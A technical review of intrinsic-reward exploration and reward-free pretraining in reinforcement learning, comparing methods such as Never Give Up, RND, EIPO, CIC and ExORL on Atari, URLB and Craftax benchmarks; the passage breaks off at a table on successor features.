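Never Give Up, whose intrinsic bonus multiplies novelty within an episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime, was the first agent to score above zero in *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-made features, averaging 8,400 points. Badia and colleagues report a median score of 1,344 per cent over 57 Atari games, on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and a human tester is 100. But in *Surround*, the agent did about as well as random play, while R2D2, the agent it was built on, got the best possible score.

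Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, attribute part of Never Give Up's weakness to giving equal experience to policies with different bonus strengths, whether or not the game requires exploration. At the start of each episode, Agent57 instead chooses one of 32 policies, each with its own bonus strength and discount factor. It favours policies with high game scores in recent episodes but still tries the others. It also estimates future task reward and future bonus with separate networks, because a single network often failed to learn both when they differed in scale or noise.

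Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. Two strong agents without intrinsic rewards, MuZero and R2D2, had beaten it on 51 and 52. Not all of the improvement came from exploration, though. In *Skiing*, the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end, so the difficulty is working out which early actions mattered. Discounting future rewards less and training on longer stretches of play both help with this without an intrinsic bonus.

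Agent57 also needed an enormous amount of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its average score in *Alien* as 3,094 after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. A later agent, MEME, scored 41,049 after 200 million frames. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reported that an agent using a novelty bonus with better learned features was the first to reach the end screen of *Pitfall!*.

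### Playing without seeing the score

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested whether a bonus alone is enough to play a game. They trained agents on forward-model error in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes, and used the task reward only to measure the results. The agents scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games with features from an inverse model, and in 70 per cent with random features. When 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* ran in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

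Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are responsible for much of this. Designers guide players through a game by showing them something new after each success, so an agent looking for novelty tends to make progress. In *Breakout*, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated as the player hits more of them. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent already knows well, so it learns to stay alive. Hiding the end-of-episode signal, as the study did, does not remove that incentive. The study did not try changing the games so that dying led somewhere new or winning led somewhere familiar, which would be needed to find out how much of the result depends on their design.

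The exceptions fit the explanation. In *Pong*, the agent's rallies grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was seeking bounces rather than points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the emulator malfunctioned. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random play. Random play is also a low standard, so beating it in three games out of four doesn't mean the agents played those games well.

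Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, asked whether a game's score is the right thing to compare with. They recorded more than 2 billion steps of play in *Breakout*, *Seaquest*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and a *Minecraft* wood-collecting task. The players were agents trained on the task reward, an intrinsic reward or both, plus one agent that acted randomly and one that did nothing. They then scored each agent on several measures, without training any agent on those measures.

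To measure an agent's similarity to humans, the researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels, then divided the number of distinct images that both the agent and the human players saw by the number that either saw. If the humans saw 100 distinct images and the agent saw 200, with 50 in common, the similarity is 50/250, or 0.2. The table gives correlations over 26 pairings of agent and environment. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly.

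| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the images seen | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Entropy and information gain correlated with human similarity more strongly than the task reward did. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, none of the three intrinsic measures had a correlation above 0.19 with task reward. The agent with the most empowerment had trained on curiosity alone and scored essentially nothing.

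So the overlap between curiosity and points in the large-scale study may reflect which games people enjoy more than it reflects tasks in general. But this evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest, because the similarity measure compares only which images turned up, not what the players did or how often they saw each image. An agent that sees very little will therefore have both low entropy and low similarity, and the sample included an agent that did nothing. Matusch and colleagues add that the human recordings were short and that they don't know what instructions the players had.

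### The same learner with different bonuses

Most record scores came from agents that differed in several ways at once. RND, for example, used 1.97 billion frames, and the original pseudo-count agent used 100 million. To isolate the bonus, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, gave every method the same learner, Rainbow, and the same 200 million frames. They compared four bonuses (two kinds of pseudo-count, RND, and the intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM) with plain ε-greedy exploration and with NoisyNets, which uses no bonus and explores by adding noise to the network's weights. They followed the usual practice of tuning each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and averaged results over five runs.

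On that game the bonuses worked. RND and both pseudo-count methods ended near 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy, and RND was no better than the older pseudo-counts. On the six other games that researchers had classed as hard because of rare rewards, Taïga and colleagues saw no visible advantage over ε-greedy, which won by a significant margin in *Gravitar*. These are some of the scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training:

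| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | RND | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 1,161 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 951 | 904 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,118 | 1,435 | 1,443 | 1,220 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 320 | 12,156 | 96 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 3,332 | 4,433 |
| Asterix | 5,722 | 4,959 | 6,489 | 5,932 | 13,982 |
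| Robotank | 62.2 | 4.6 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 63.9 |

Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by about as much in others. Methods that did better on *Montezuma's Revenge* tended to do worse on the rest. Only NoisyNets improved on ε-greedy by a significant margin overall.

Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' poor results. The first was that tuning on a game as unusual as *Montezuma's Revenge* had made the bonuses too strong. They retuned RND and one pseudo-count method on five easier games, which raised scores on those five but not on other easy games. The second was that the bonuses needed more training time. They extended training to 1 billion frames, but scores on the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, and only RND benefited in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

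Scores on *Venture* suggest that these results look so different from the earlier ones because the learning algorithms differ. In Burda and colleagues' test, PPO scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with RND. Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration reached 1,460 after 50 million frames without a bonus. Taïga and colleagues point out that Rainbow stores past experience and replays the surprising parts more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus to lead it back there. This fits Sorg, Singh and Lewis's conjecture that a separate reward helps less as the agent improves.

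The comparison leaves out some of what made RND successful. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they used RND's bonus without its other techniques. One of these was a longer horizon for task reward. Burda and colleagues had found that raising the task reward's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but Taïga and colleagues kept it at 0.99. So 5,000 points isn't necessarily the best RND can do, and the 8,152 points weren't due to the bonus alone.

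Later tests gave broadly similar results. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) again found that several bonuses beat plain Rainbow on *Montezuma's Revenge* by similar amounts. The bonuses differed only when the game repeated the agent's previous action more often, and then a new count-based bonus outperformed RND. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several exploration methods on six Atari games. One bonus, ACB, helped the agent learn *Pong* quickly at first but kept it from reaching the best policy. In *Q\*bert*, the agent using ACB settled on a mediocre policy.

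### A new map every episode

An Atari game has the same rooms in every episode, so an agent can count its visits to each place across all of training. Many newer tests generate a new map for every episode, which makes such a lifetime count hard to define. If the agent counts visits by coordinate, it will soon have visited every coordinate, even though the same coordinate can be a corridor in one map and a treasure room in the next. If it counts each map's cells separately, earlier episodes have no effect on the counts in a new map. Restarting the count every episode avoids the problem, because the count then only tracks where the agent has been on the current map.

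*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) compared the two timescales, using RND as the lifetime bonus and E3B as the episodic one. E3B applies the elliptical bonus to features from an inverse model and clears its memory after each episode. E3B explored better in Habitat, a simulator that puts the agent in a different home each episode. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the rooms never change, RND did well and E3B did poorly. The product of the two bonuses nearly matched RND in *Montezuma's Revenge* and beat it in Habitat, though E3B alone was still the best there. A designer who doesn't know how much the environment will vary therefore has a reason to use the product.

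NovelD combines the timescales differently, rewarding the agent for a rise in RND error from one step to the next, but only on the first visit to a state in that episode. Moving from a state with an error of 0.2 to one with 0.7 earns up to 0.5 the first time, and going back earns nothing. The agent therefore gets its reward at the border between familiar and unfamiliar states.

Episodic bonuses also require the agent to remember earlier parts of the episode. Two corridors may look the same, but only the one the agent hasn't yet entered will earn a bonus, and a policy that sees just the current image can't tell them apart. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that in grid navigation E3B nearly counts positions within the episode, and concludes that the bonus and the memory design depend on each other. A comparison of bonuses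 that uses only one kind of memory may therefore be measuring how well each bonus suits that memory.

Rewarding distinct skills seems to help agents find rare task rewards less than rewarding novelty does. In MiniGrid, Kayal and colleagues found that DIAYN's recognisable skills did not promote exploration, although bonuses based on visit counts did.

### When the bonus competes with the task

Chen, Hong and colleagues built a small world to show how a bonus can lead an agent away from an easy reward. The agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch around itself. It earns a task reward of 1 for every step it spends at a goal near the top of the map, while red dots appear at random places along a corridor at the bottom. The dots give no task reward, but their positions are always new, so they keep producing RND reward. An agent trained on the sum of both rewards did worse than one trained on the task reward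 alone, because it could earn more combined reward by patrolling the corridor.

Count bonuses don't prevent this. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can either inspect something informative or keep a random display running. With a bonus of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier sightings, the agent earns about 44.6 for 64 observations spread evenly over 16 labels, but only about 19.9 if they cover just two labels. Inspection produces few distinct observations, so the display earns a larger bonus. The paper proves that over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus in this setting skips the inspection.

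The simplest remedy is to weaken the bonus, but the right strength differs from game to game. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried several strengths on a selection of Atari games, and none consistently improved on RND's usual setting. Making the bonus about as large as the task reward helped a great deal in *James Bond* but hurt performance in *Yars' Revenge*. The gain in *James Bond* would have been hard to predict, because it is considered an easy game for exploration.

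Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the strength during training. The aim is to maximise the sum of both rewards on condition that the agent gives up no task reward:

maximise J_task(π) + J_bonus(π), subject to J_task(π) = the best possible J_task

Here J is the expected return of policy π. Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as a stand-in. The main policy then learns from

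(1 + α) × r_task + r_bonus

and the number α changes according to how the two policies compare:

α ← α − step size × (task return of the main policy − task return of the task-only policy)

If the main policy earns 3 points per episode, the task-only policy earns 5 and the step size is 0.1, α rises by 0.2 and the task reward counts for more. If the main policy earns more than the task-only policy, exploration is helping, so α falls and the bonus counts for more. EIPO alternates between the two policies, using data from one to estimate how well the other would perform. This works only while they behave similarly, so each update limits how much they can differ.

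In the world with the corridor, α fell until the agent found the goal and later rose, and EIPO did better than either the bonus or the task reward alone. Chen and colleagues then tested 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method and game. They report the probability that one method outscores another, so 0.5 means no difference. RND outscored the task reward alone with probability 0.49 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), and EIPO with RND did so with probability 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67). The RND result agrees with Taïga and colleagues, who used Rainbow. Chen and colleagues used PPO, so the earlier result is less likely to be specific to Rainbow.

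EIPO helped mostly by preventing the intrinsic bonus from lowering task scores. In the games where training with RND already beat training on the task reward alone, EIPO's average score relative to PPO was 436, compared with 427 for RND with a rescaled task reward, and the confidence intervals ran from about 100 to nearly 900. The results were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with ICM without changing the other settings. The safeguard offers little protection if the task-only policy is stuck at a low score, because the main policy can match that score and still miss most of the available reward.

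A common alternative is to reduce the bonus on a fixed schedule. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that never fades may bias the final policy away from the best one, and a schedule limits this effect. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a steadily shrinking bonus beat a constant one, but EIPO outscored the shrinking bonus with probability 0.59. In most games α rose over time, which reduced the bonus's influence as a schedule would. In *Carnival* α fell late in training, just as the score jumped, so a schedule would have removed the bonus when it was most useful.

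Agent57 sets the bonus's strength once per episode, and EIPO sets one value for the whole game at each stage of training. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the right balance may also vary from state to state. Some designers still prefer a schedule. In language model training, *ICPO* (2025) gives more weight to a reward based on the model's own output probabilities over the first 40 per cent of training, then reduces that weight, on the theory that the unlikely answers left by the end are mostly noise.

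## Does training without task rewards speed up later learning?

Before 2021, studies of pretraining without task rewards used different robots, learning algorithms and amounts of practice, so it was hard to tell which intrinsic reward prepared an agent best, or whether pretraining was better than starting from scratch.

### A common test

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark to settle such questions. It has three simulated bodies with four tasks each:

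- The walker, a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run or flip.
- The quadruped has to stand, walk, run or jump.
- The arm, which has a three-fingered hand, has to reach one of four targets.

An agent pretrains with one body for up to 2 million steps on an intrinsic reward alone. It then trains on one of that body's tasks for 100,000 steps with the task reward. All agents that receive the same kind of input use the same learning algorithm, so only their intrinsic rewards differ. The task-supervised reference is the same algorithm trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

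The benchmark compares eight intrinsic rewards from three families. Disagreement, ICM and RND reward an agent for meeting things it can't predict. APT and Proto-RL reward it for visiting many states. DIAYN, APS and SMM reward it for learning distinct skills, though APS and SMM also reward visiting many states. No method matched the reference score on most tasks, and the best reached 40 to 70 per cent of that score.

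A year later, *CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reran all eight with the benchmark's code and added its own method, contrastive intrinsic control (CIC). These agents received direct readings of the body's state instead of images. The table gives their average scores as a percentage of the reference, calculated from the paper's results.

| Pretraining reward | Family | Walker | Quadruped | Arm | Average |
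|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | – | 69 | 28 | 49 | 49 |
| ICM | Prediction | 59 | 20 | 49 | 43 |
| Disagreement | Prediction | 50 | 43 | 60 | 51 |
| RND | Prediction | 69 | 67 | 53 | 63 |
| APT | Coverage | 73 | 78 | 45 | 66 |
| Proto-RL | Coverage | 68 | 59 | 67 | 65 |
| SMM | Skills | 71 | 11 | 21 | 34 |
| DIAYN | Skills | 45 | 71 | 15 | 44 |
| APS | Skills | 51 | 48 | 38 | 46 |
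| CIC | Skills | 82 | 73 | 74 | 76 |

With the same 100,000 steps of practice, an agent that had not pretrained scored 49 per cent on average. Four of the eight original methods scored lower, so 2 million steps of pretraining had given their agents a worse starting point than random settings. RND, APT and Proto-RL scored higher, largely because of their results on the quadruped, which learns slowly from scratch. DIAYN scored more than twice as high as the from-scratch agent on the quadruped, but less than a third as high on the arm.

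The order of the top three original methods is unreliable. In the benchmark paper, the quadruped scored 826 points for walking after pretraining with RND and 434 after APT, but in the 2022 rerun it scored 536 and 770. Laskin and colleagues also tried several settings for each method and kept those that performed best, which a designer could not do before knowing the task.

### Longer pretraining and harder inputs

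The main attraction of pretraining is that an agent can do a lot of it without anyone writing a reward. The benchmark tested 18 combinations of method family, body and input type (state readings or images), each after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps of pretraining. In 9 of the 18, more pretraining brought no improvement or made the results worse. Laskin and colleagues call this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods they tested. As pretraining grew from 100,000 to 2 million steps, the quadruped's walking score rose from 229 to 826 with RND but fell from 185 to 143 with ICM. An agent trained from scratch scored 229.

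The tasks were harder to learn from images, and most methods lost 20 to 50 per cent of their score. Scores from training from scratch also fell, which left more room for pretraining to help. On the walking task, the walker scored 141 when trained from scratch, 424 after pretraining on disagreement and 35 after APT. An agent that learns from images has to learn to represent its surroundings as well as to move, and it can do part of that before it knows the task.

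A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal scores for an agent that learned a world model from images. It also noted that the surroundings are almost identical in pretraining and practice, which makes it easier for such an agent to learn how they work. A high score therefore shows that an agent can learn about one body and reuse that knowledge with the same body. The paper found that pretraining still helped when the surroundings looked different or behaved somewhat differently, but it advised further precautions before using such agents in the real world.

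### When falling over ends the episode

The skill methods' poor results were surprising because DIAYN had earlier taught simulated robots to run, jump and flip. Laskin and colleagues attribute the difference to when episodes end. The earlier tests used OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulations in which an episode ends as soon as the robot loses its balance. The benchmark uses the DeepMind Control Suite, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the robot falls.

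They compared the two collections' versions of Hopper, a one-legged robot. One agent pretrained on DIAYN, another on ICM, and a third on a constant reward of 1 per step. No agent received the task reward for hopping, but the researchers recorded how much of it each would have earned:

- In Gym, the constant reward did best because the agent learned to stand and balance, and DIAYN did better than ICM.
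- In the Control Suite, the constant reward and DIAYN both scored close to zero, and ICM did better.

A constant reward favours a behaviour only if it makes the episode last longer. Its success in Gym therefore came from the rule that ended episodes, and DIAYN benefited from the same rule. The large-scale study of curiosity in video games had hidden the end of the episode from its agents to avoid this effect.

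The test compared two simulations instead of switching the rule on and off in one, so other differences between them may have contributed to the result. ICM's lead in the Control Suite was also tiny in absolute terms, since the best score there was about 3 out of a possible 1,000.

Laskin and colleagues attribute DIAYN's collapse to the number of behaviours its classifier has to tell apart. If every fall ends the episode, the agent mostly experiences ways of staying upright, which a few skills can cover. If the agent can lie on the ground for 1,000 steps, it can make its skills distinguishable by holding a different pose for each one, as the DIAYN agents did.

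Their remedy, CIC, trains two networks so that the features of each transition (a state and the one after it) match the features of the skill code that produced it. The agent earns a reward for transitions that are far from their nearest neighbours in this feature space, much as in APT. The skill code has 64 numbers, compared with 16 possible skills for DIAYN in the benchmark. When the researchers cut the code to fewer than 10 numbers, CIC seemed to do no better than earlier skill methods.

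Laskin (2022), in *Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control*, concludes that maximising mutual information between skills and behaviour is a sound objective, and that earlier methods merely approximated it badly. The results only partly support this, because CIC's reward doesn't include a term for how recognisable a skill is. When Laskin, Liu and colleagues added one in *Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, the final version of the CIC paper, the average score on the walker and quadruped fell from 80 to 62 per cent of the reference. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of balancing the two terms. Another explanation is that matching skills to behaviour is good for learning features but works poorly as a reward. Zheng and colleagues' later experiments with METRA also suggest this.

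### Keeping the experience instead of the policy

An agent in the benchmark starts its practice with its pretrained networks and an empty memory. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tried the opposite with a procedure called ExORL:

1. An agent explores on an intrinsic reward, usually for 1 million steps, and stores everything that happens.
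2. A program works out the task reward for every stored step.
3. A new agent learns the task from the labelled data, without acting in the environment at all.

The new agent gets a million reward labels but no practice. In a simulator, a formula can produce these labels with very little computation. If a person had to judge each step, labeling would take far more effort than the practice it replaces.

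Yarats and colleagues compared data collected using Proto-RL's intrinsic reward with data from an agent that was learning to make a simulated walker stand. They trained new agents on each data set to stand, walk, run and flip. On average, agents trained on the Proto-RL data scored 106 per cent higher. In a related test, a single set of exploratory data was enough to nearly solve standing and walking, but the running score remained well below the best possible.

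Exploratory data also helped in small amounts. When a quarter of the data came from Proto-RL and the rest from an agent practising one task, new agents learned a different task almost as well as from Proto-RL data alone. Data from an agent rewarded with the sum of a task reward and the intrinsic reward transferred from standing to walking, but not from running forwards to running backwards, where the movements differ much more.

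In the benchmark, ICM agents did worse after pretraining than agents trained from scratch. But when Yarats and colleagues varied the amount of walker data from 100,000 to 10 million steps, ICM's data gave the best results at the upper end. So an agent trained on an intrinsic reward can collect useful experience and still end up with a policy that is a poor starting point for later learning.

This may also explain why longer pretraining often failed to help in the benchmark. A pretrained policy reflects the agent's most recent behavior, while a stored dataset keeps everything the agent did. In ExORL, more data generally improved results, and new agents trained only on the later part of the data did worse.

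*The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2022) independently proposed the same way of judging exploration, by relabelling the data and training new policies on it.

### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

An agent can also keep its experience in the form of a world model, which it can use to train a new policy without acting. In November 2026, Keller and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far. They built 24 intrinsic rewards into DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policies on imagined sequences of 15 steps. Nine encourage curiosity, through prediction error, disagreement or learning progress. Four encourage coverage, and eleven encourage control or distinct skills. Each reward could affect the world model only through the experience it led the agent to collect.

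Each agent had two policies. An exploration policy, trained on the intrinsic reward, chose the agent's actions during pretraining. A task policy was trained only in imagination, using task rewards predicted by a separate network. That network learned from the real task rewards that the environment gave during pretraining, but Keller and colleagues prevented it from influencing the world model or the exploration policy.

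In their "zero-shot" tests, the agents therefore had no practice on the task but did have task rewards, for up to 1 million steps in the robot simulations and up to 5 million in Craftax, the crafting game described below. As in ExORL, the tests measure whether exploration without a task collects the right experience, assuming someone can label all of it with rewards.

Several intrinsic rewards matched the task-supervised reference after 1 million steps of exploration, in tests on 25 tasks with simulated bodies and state readings as input. Disagreement, conditional information gain (CIG) and Never Give Up were among the best. For these bodies, an agent exploring without a task gathered experience about as useful as an agent working on the task.

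Craftax was much harder. In this game, the agent sees images, gathers resources and makes tools, and it earns rewards for achievements such as crafting a stone pickaxe. Many achievements require earlier ones, so an agent that never collects wood can't discover the achievements that depend on it. The best agent reached 51 per cent of the reference. Plain prediction error did well here, although it was not among the leaders with simulated bodies.

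### Which rewards failed with images

Many of the coverage and skill rewards that had beaten random exploration with simulated bodies did no better than it in Craftax. To test whether images were the cause, Keller and colleagues also trained walkers from camera images. Curiosity and coverage rewards still worked well, but skill and control rewards did much worse than they had with state readings. So images seem to be a problem for skill rewards in particular, while the trouble coverage rewards had in Craftax has more to do with the game.

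Keller and colleagues suspect that the skill methods struggle because they have to estimate mutual information from complicated inputs. The study was also a hard test for these methods because the task policy did not receive a skill code. The agent therefore could not reuse its learned skills, which could help only by producing useful data. Some methods were also simplified. For example, the empowerment rewards covered only one step ahead, which is often too short to show what an agent could do with a key or a tool.

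The type of world model also mattered. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing what the agent observes, and Keller and colleagues compared it with two versions that learn compressed features without reconstruction. Reconstruction generally gave better results in Craftax, but skill rewards worked better without it.

The problem with early endings may also affect these results. Keller and colleagues' agents learn to predict when an episode will end, and their imagined rewards stop at that point. A Craftax player can die, so an agent that collects intrinsic reward has a reason to stay alive, and staying alive also helps it earn achievements. Keller and colleagues did not test how much this contributed to the results.

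### Practice after pretraining

In the adaptation tests, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and stored experience but reset the task policy and the reward predictor. They trained both briefly in imagination, then let the agent practise the task. This design isolates the value of the world model and stored experience, whereas the 2021 benchmark mostly measured that of a pretrained policy. The new reward predictor starts learning from stored experience, so the agent presumably benefits here too from reward labels collected during pretraining.

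After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the agent that had pretrained on Never Give Up scored 15.8. An agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and needed about 3.11 million to reach 15.8. Pretraining therefore cut the practice needed to reach that score by a factor of 6.2.

Keller and colleagues think Never Give Up does well in Craftax because its two kinds of novelty, within an episode and over a lifetime, act as an additional memory, which helps when achievements build on one another. Their set-up makes this explanation less convincing, because while the exploration policy trains in imagination, novelty "within the episode" covers only the current 15-step imagined sequence. That is long enough to discourage the agent from going round in circles, but too short to record which tools it made several minutes ago.

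More elaborate rewards were often no better than simple ones. The table shows how much higher scores were after adaptation than after training from scratch, in percentage points of the task-supervised reference. Each figure is an average over nine settings: Craftax, the walker with state readings, and the walker with images, each with three types of world model.

| Idea | Simpler reward | More elaborate rewards |
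|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Plain prediction error, 17.7 | ICM, 12.8; C-TeC, 0.8 |
| Disagreement | Plain disagreement, 19.8 | MAX, 18.0; CIG, 10.7 |
| Novelty | RND, 20.1 | Never Give Up, 23.8 |
| Coverage | APT, −1.7 | Proto-RL, 25.8 |

ICM and C-TeC learn special features for their prediction errors, and MAX and CIG use more complex measures of disagreement. Those additions didn't help in this agent. Its world model had already learned features, so ICM's encoder perhaps had less to add. CIG may not have helped because these nine settings had no added random distractions, and Joseph and colleagues found its clearest advantage in environments that had them.

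Proto-RL has the highest score in the table, although Keller and colleagues rank curiosity as the strongest family overall. APT's low score is weak evidence about the original method, because the version Keller and colleagues tested learned its features differently. They also caution that the rewards in each row differ in more than complexity.

### Why more imagined training hurt

An agent with a world model can keep training its task policy in imagination without taking more steps in the environment. Keller and colleagues tested 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 of these updates before practice began, and averaged the results over seven of the best rewards. With the walker, more imagined training improved scores both before and after practice. In Craftax, it improved scores before practice up to 50,000 updates but worsened scores after practice. With 500,000 updates, scores before practice improved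 no further and adaptation was significantly worse.

Their explanation is that the world model predicts familiar situations well and unfamiliar ones badly. Suppose the agent has often collected wood during pretraining but has rarely made a pickaxe. It can become very good at collecting wood in imagination, because the model is accurate there. But it can't learn what a pickaxe makes possible, because the model was trained on too few examples of it. By the time real practice starts, the policy follows its wood-collecting routine so consistently that it seldom tries anything else. A less trained policy would behave more randomly and come across new achievements sooner.

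The study doesn't directly test whether imagined training itself does harm. The 500,000-update agents kept the task policy that had trained throughout pretraining, while the world model was still changing, whereas the other agents started a new policy once the model was fixed. The decline from 5,000 to 50,000 updates is therefore better evidence of such harm than the result at 500,000.

### Random actions and related tasks

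Pretraining on an intrinsic reward should be compared with simpler ways of preparing an agent, the simplest of which is collecting data with random actions. In ExORL, data from random actions worked better for the robot arm than data from any of the exploring agents. The exploring agents moved the arm outside its work area, where there was little task reward, while random actions kept the hand close to its starting position and to the targets. For the walker, random data was much worse than exploratory data because random movements rarely keep a robot upright.

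In Craftax, pretraining with random actions did as well as pretraining with many coverage and skill rewards. A study whose only baseline is training from scratch can therefore credit an intrinsic reward with gains that any million steps of experience would have produced.

Another alternative is to pretrain on a related task. Keller and colleagues tested how well the walker's pretraining transferred to walking and running, and compared the results with those of an agent that had gathered its data while learning to stand. Curiosity rewards led to the best transfer, whether the agent's input was state readings or images. This agrees with ExORL's result for the same body.

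Learning to stand is a weak comparison, however, because an agent that has learned to stand spends most of its time still. An agent that had learned to walk might be much better prepared to run. Training on several tasks at once would be an even stronger comparison, but neither study tried it.

Keller and colleagues also tested transfer in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm explored in a setting designed for moving a kettle. The agent trained with RND learned to use the microwave with a 100 per cent success rate. No agent trained with any of the 24 rewards succeeded with a hinged cabinet, and only the Proto-RL agent succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20 per cent of attempts.

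### When does pretraining pay for itself?

The sixfold saving in Craftax leaves out the 5 million steps that the agent spent on pretraining. If they count, the totals for n tasks, in millions of steps, are

with pretraining: 5 + 0.5n

from scratch: 3.11n

| Number of tasks | With pretraining | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 31.1 |

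Pretraining takes 5 million steps and saves 2.61 million per task, so after two tasks it has saved slightly more steps than it took. This assumes that later tasks would save as much as the first, but Keller and colleagues tested adaptation in Craftax with only one reward, the game's own. Never Give Up was also the best of 24 rewards combined with three world models, and a designer would not know in advance which combination to choose.

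The figure of 3.11 million is approximate. It comes from a smoothed learning curve for an agent that still acted somewhat randomly, while the score of 15.8 comes from an agent that always took its preferred action. Keller and colleagues call their efficiency figures descriptive estimates for this reason. With two tasks, the advantage is only 220,000 steps, and an error of 4 per cent in the 3.11 million figure would eliminate it.

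The 2021 benchmark leads to a similar answer. Its reference agents trained for 2 million steps on each task, so a pretrained agent that matches them after 100,000 steps of practice saves at most 1.9 million steps per task. Since pretraining took 2 million steps, it can reduce the total only if the same pretrained agent is used for at least two tasks.

Training every task from scratch is also wasteful, because a designer with two Craftax tasks could train an agent on the first and reuse its world model for the second. If this saved more than about 7 per cent of the steps on the second task, pretraining would no longer take fewer steps in total. The threshold would rise to about 45 per cent on each later task with three tasks, and about 75 per cent with ten. The case for pretraining is therefore stronger when there are more tasks. It is also stronger when the tasks have less in common, because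 an agent trained on one would then be of little help with the next.

Counting every step equally may understate the benefit of pretraining if steps without a task are easy to collect. The benchmark treats these steps as unlimited, which is reasonable for a simulator that can run day and night but less so for a physical robot. Laskin and colleagues warn that CIC's walker and quadruped learned chaotic movements that would probably break a real machine. Reward labels can also be hard to obtain, and Keller and colleagues' agents had access to them throughout pretraining. If a person had to provide those labels, most of the reduction in task practice would require far more labelling.

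## Can one agent act well on any reward given after training?

The agents in the last section had to practise a new task or train a new policy for it. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) describe a more ambitious goal, which they call zero-shot reinforcement learning. The agent first learns from a record of states and actions that contains no rewards. It then receives a reward function and must immediately produce a good policy using only simple calculations, with no planning or further learning.

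Touati and colleagues call an agent truly zero-shot only if it receives the reward as a formula rather than as a set of labelled states, but later papers use the term in both cases.

In principle, a designer could list every possible reward to some level of precision and train a policy for each, but the list would be far too long. A practical method has to use what different tasks have in common. For example, an agent that can get from a to b and from b to c can also get from a to c.

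### Successor features

Suppose a short list of numbers φ(s), the features, describes each state, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = w · φ(s). The weights can then move outside the expected return:

E[r(s₁) + γr(s₂) + γ²r(s₃) + …] = w · E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …] = w · ψ

The quantities in ψ are the policy's successor features, the expected discounted sums of the features the agent encounters when it follows the policy. They don't depend on the reward, so the agent can learn them in advance. Multiplying them by a new reward's weights gives the policy's value for that reward.

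Touati and colleagues use a ring of states as an example. Suppose it has twelve rooms, numbered 0 to 11 like the hours on a clock, and the agent can stay put or step to either neighbour. The two features of room s are cos(30s°) and sin(30s°), which give its position on a circle. If the reward is 1 in room 3 and 0 elsewhere, a least-squares regression on all twelve rooms gives the weights (0, 1/6). If the goal is room 0, it gives (1/6, 0). For an agent that starts in room 0, with γ = 0.5, three policies compare as follows:

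| Policy | Successor features | Estimated value, goal in room 3 | Estimated value, goal in room 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
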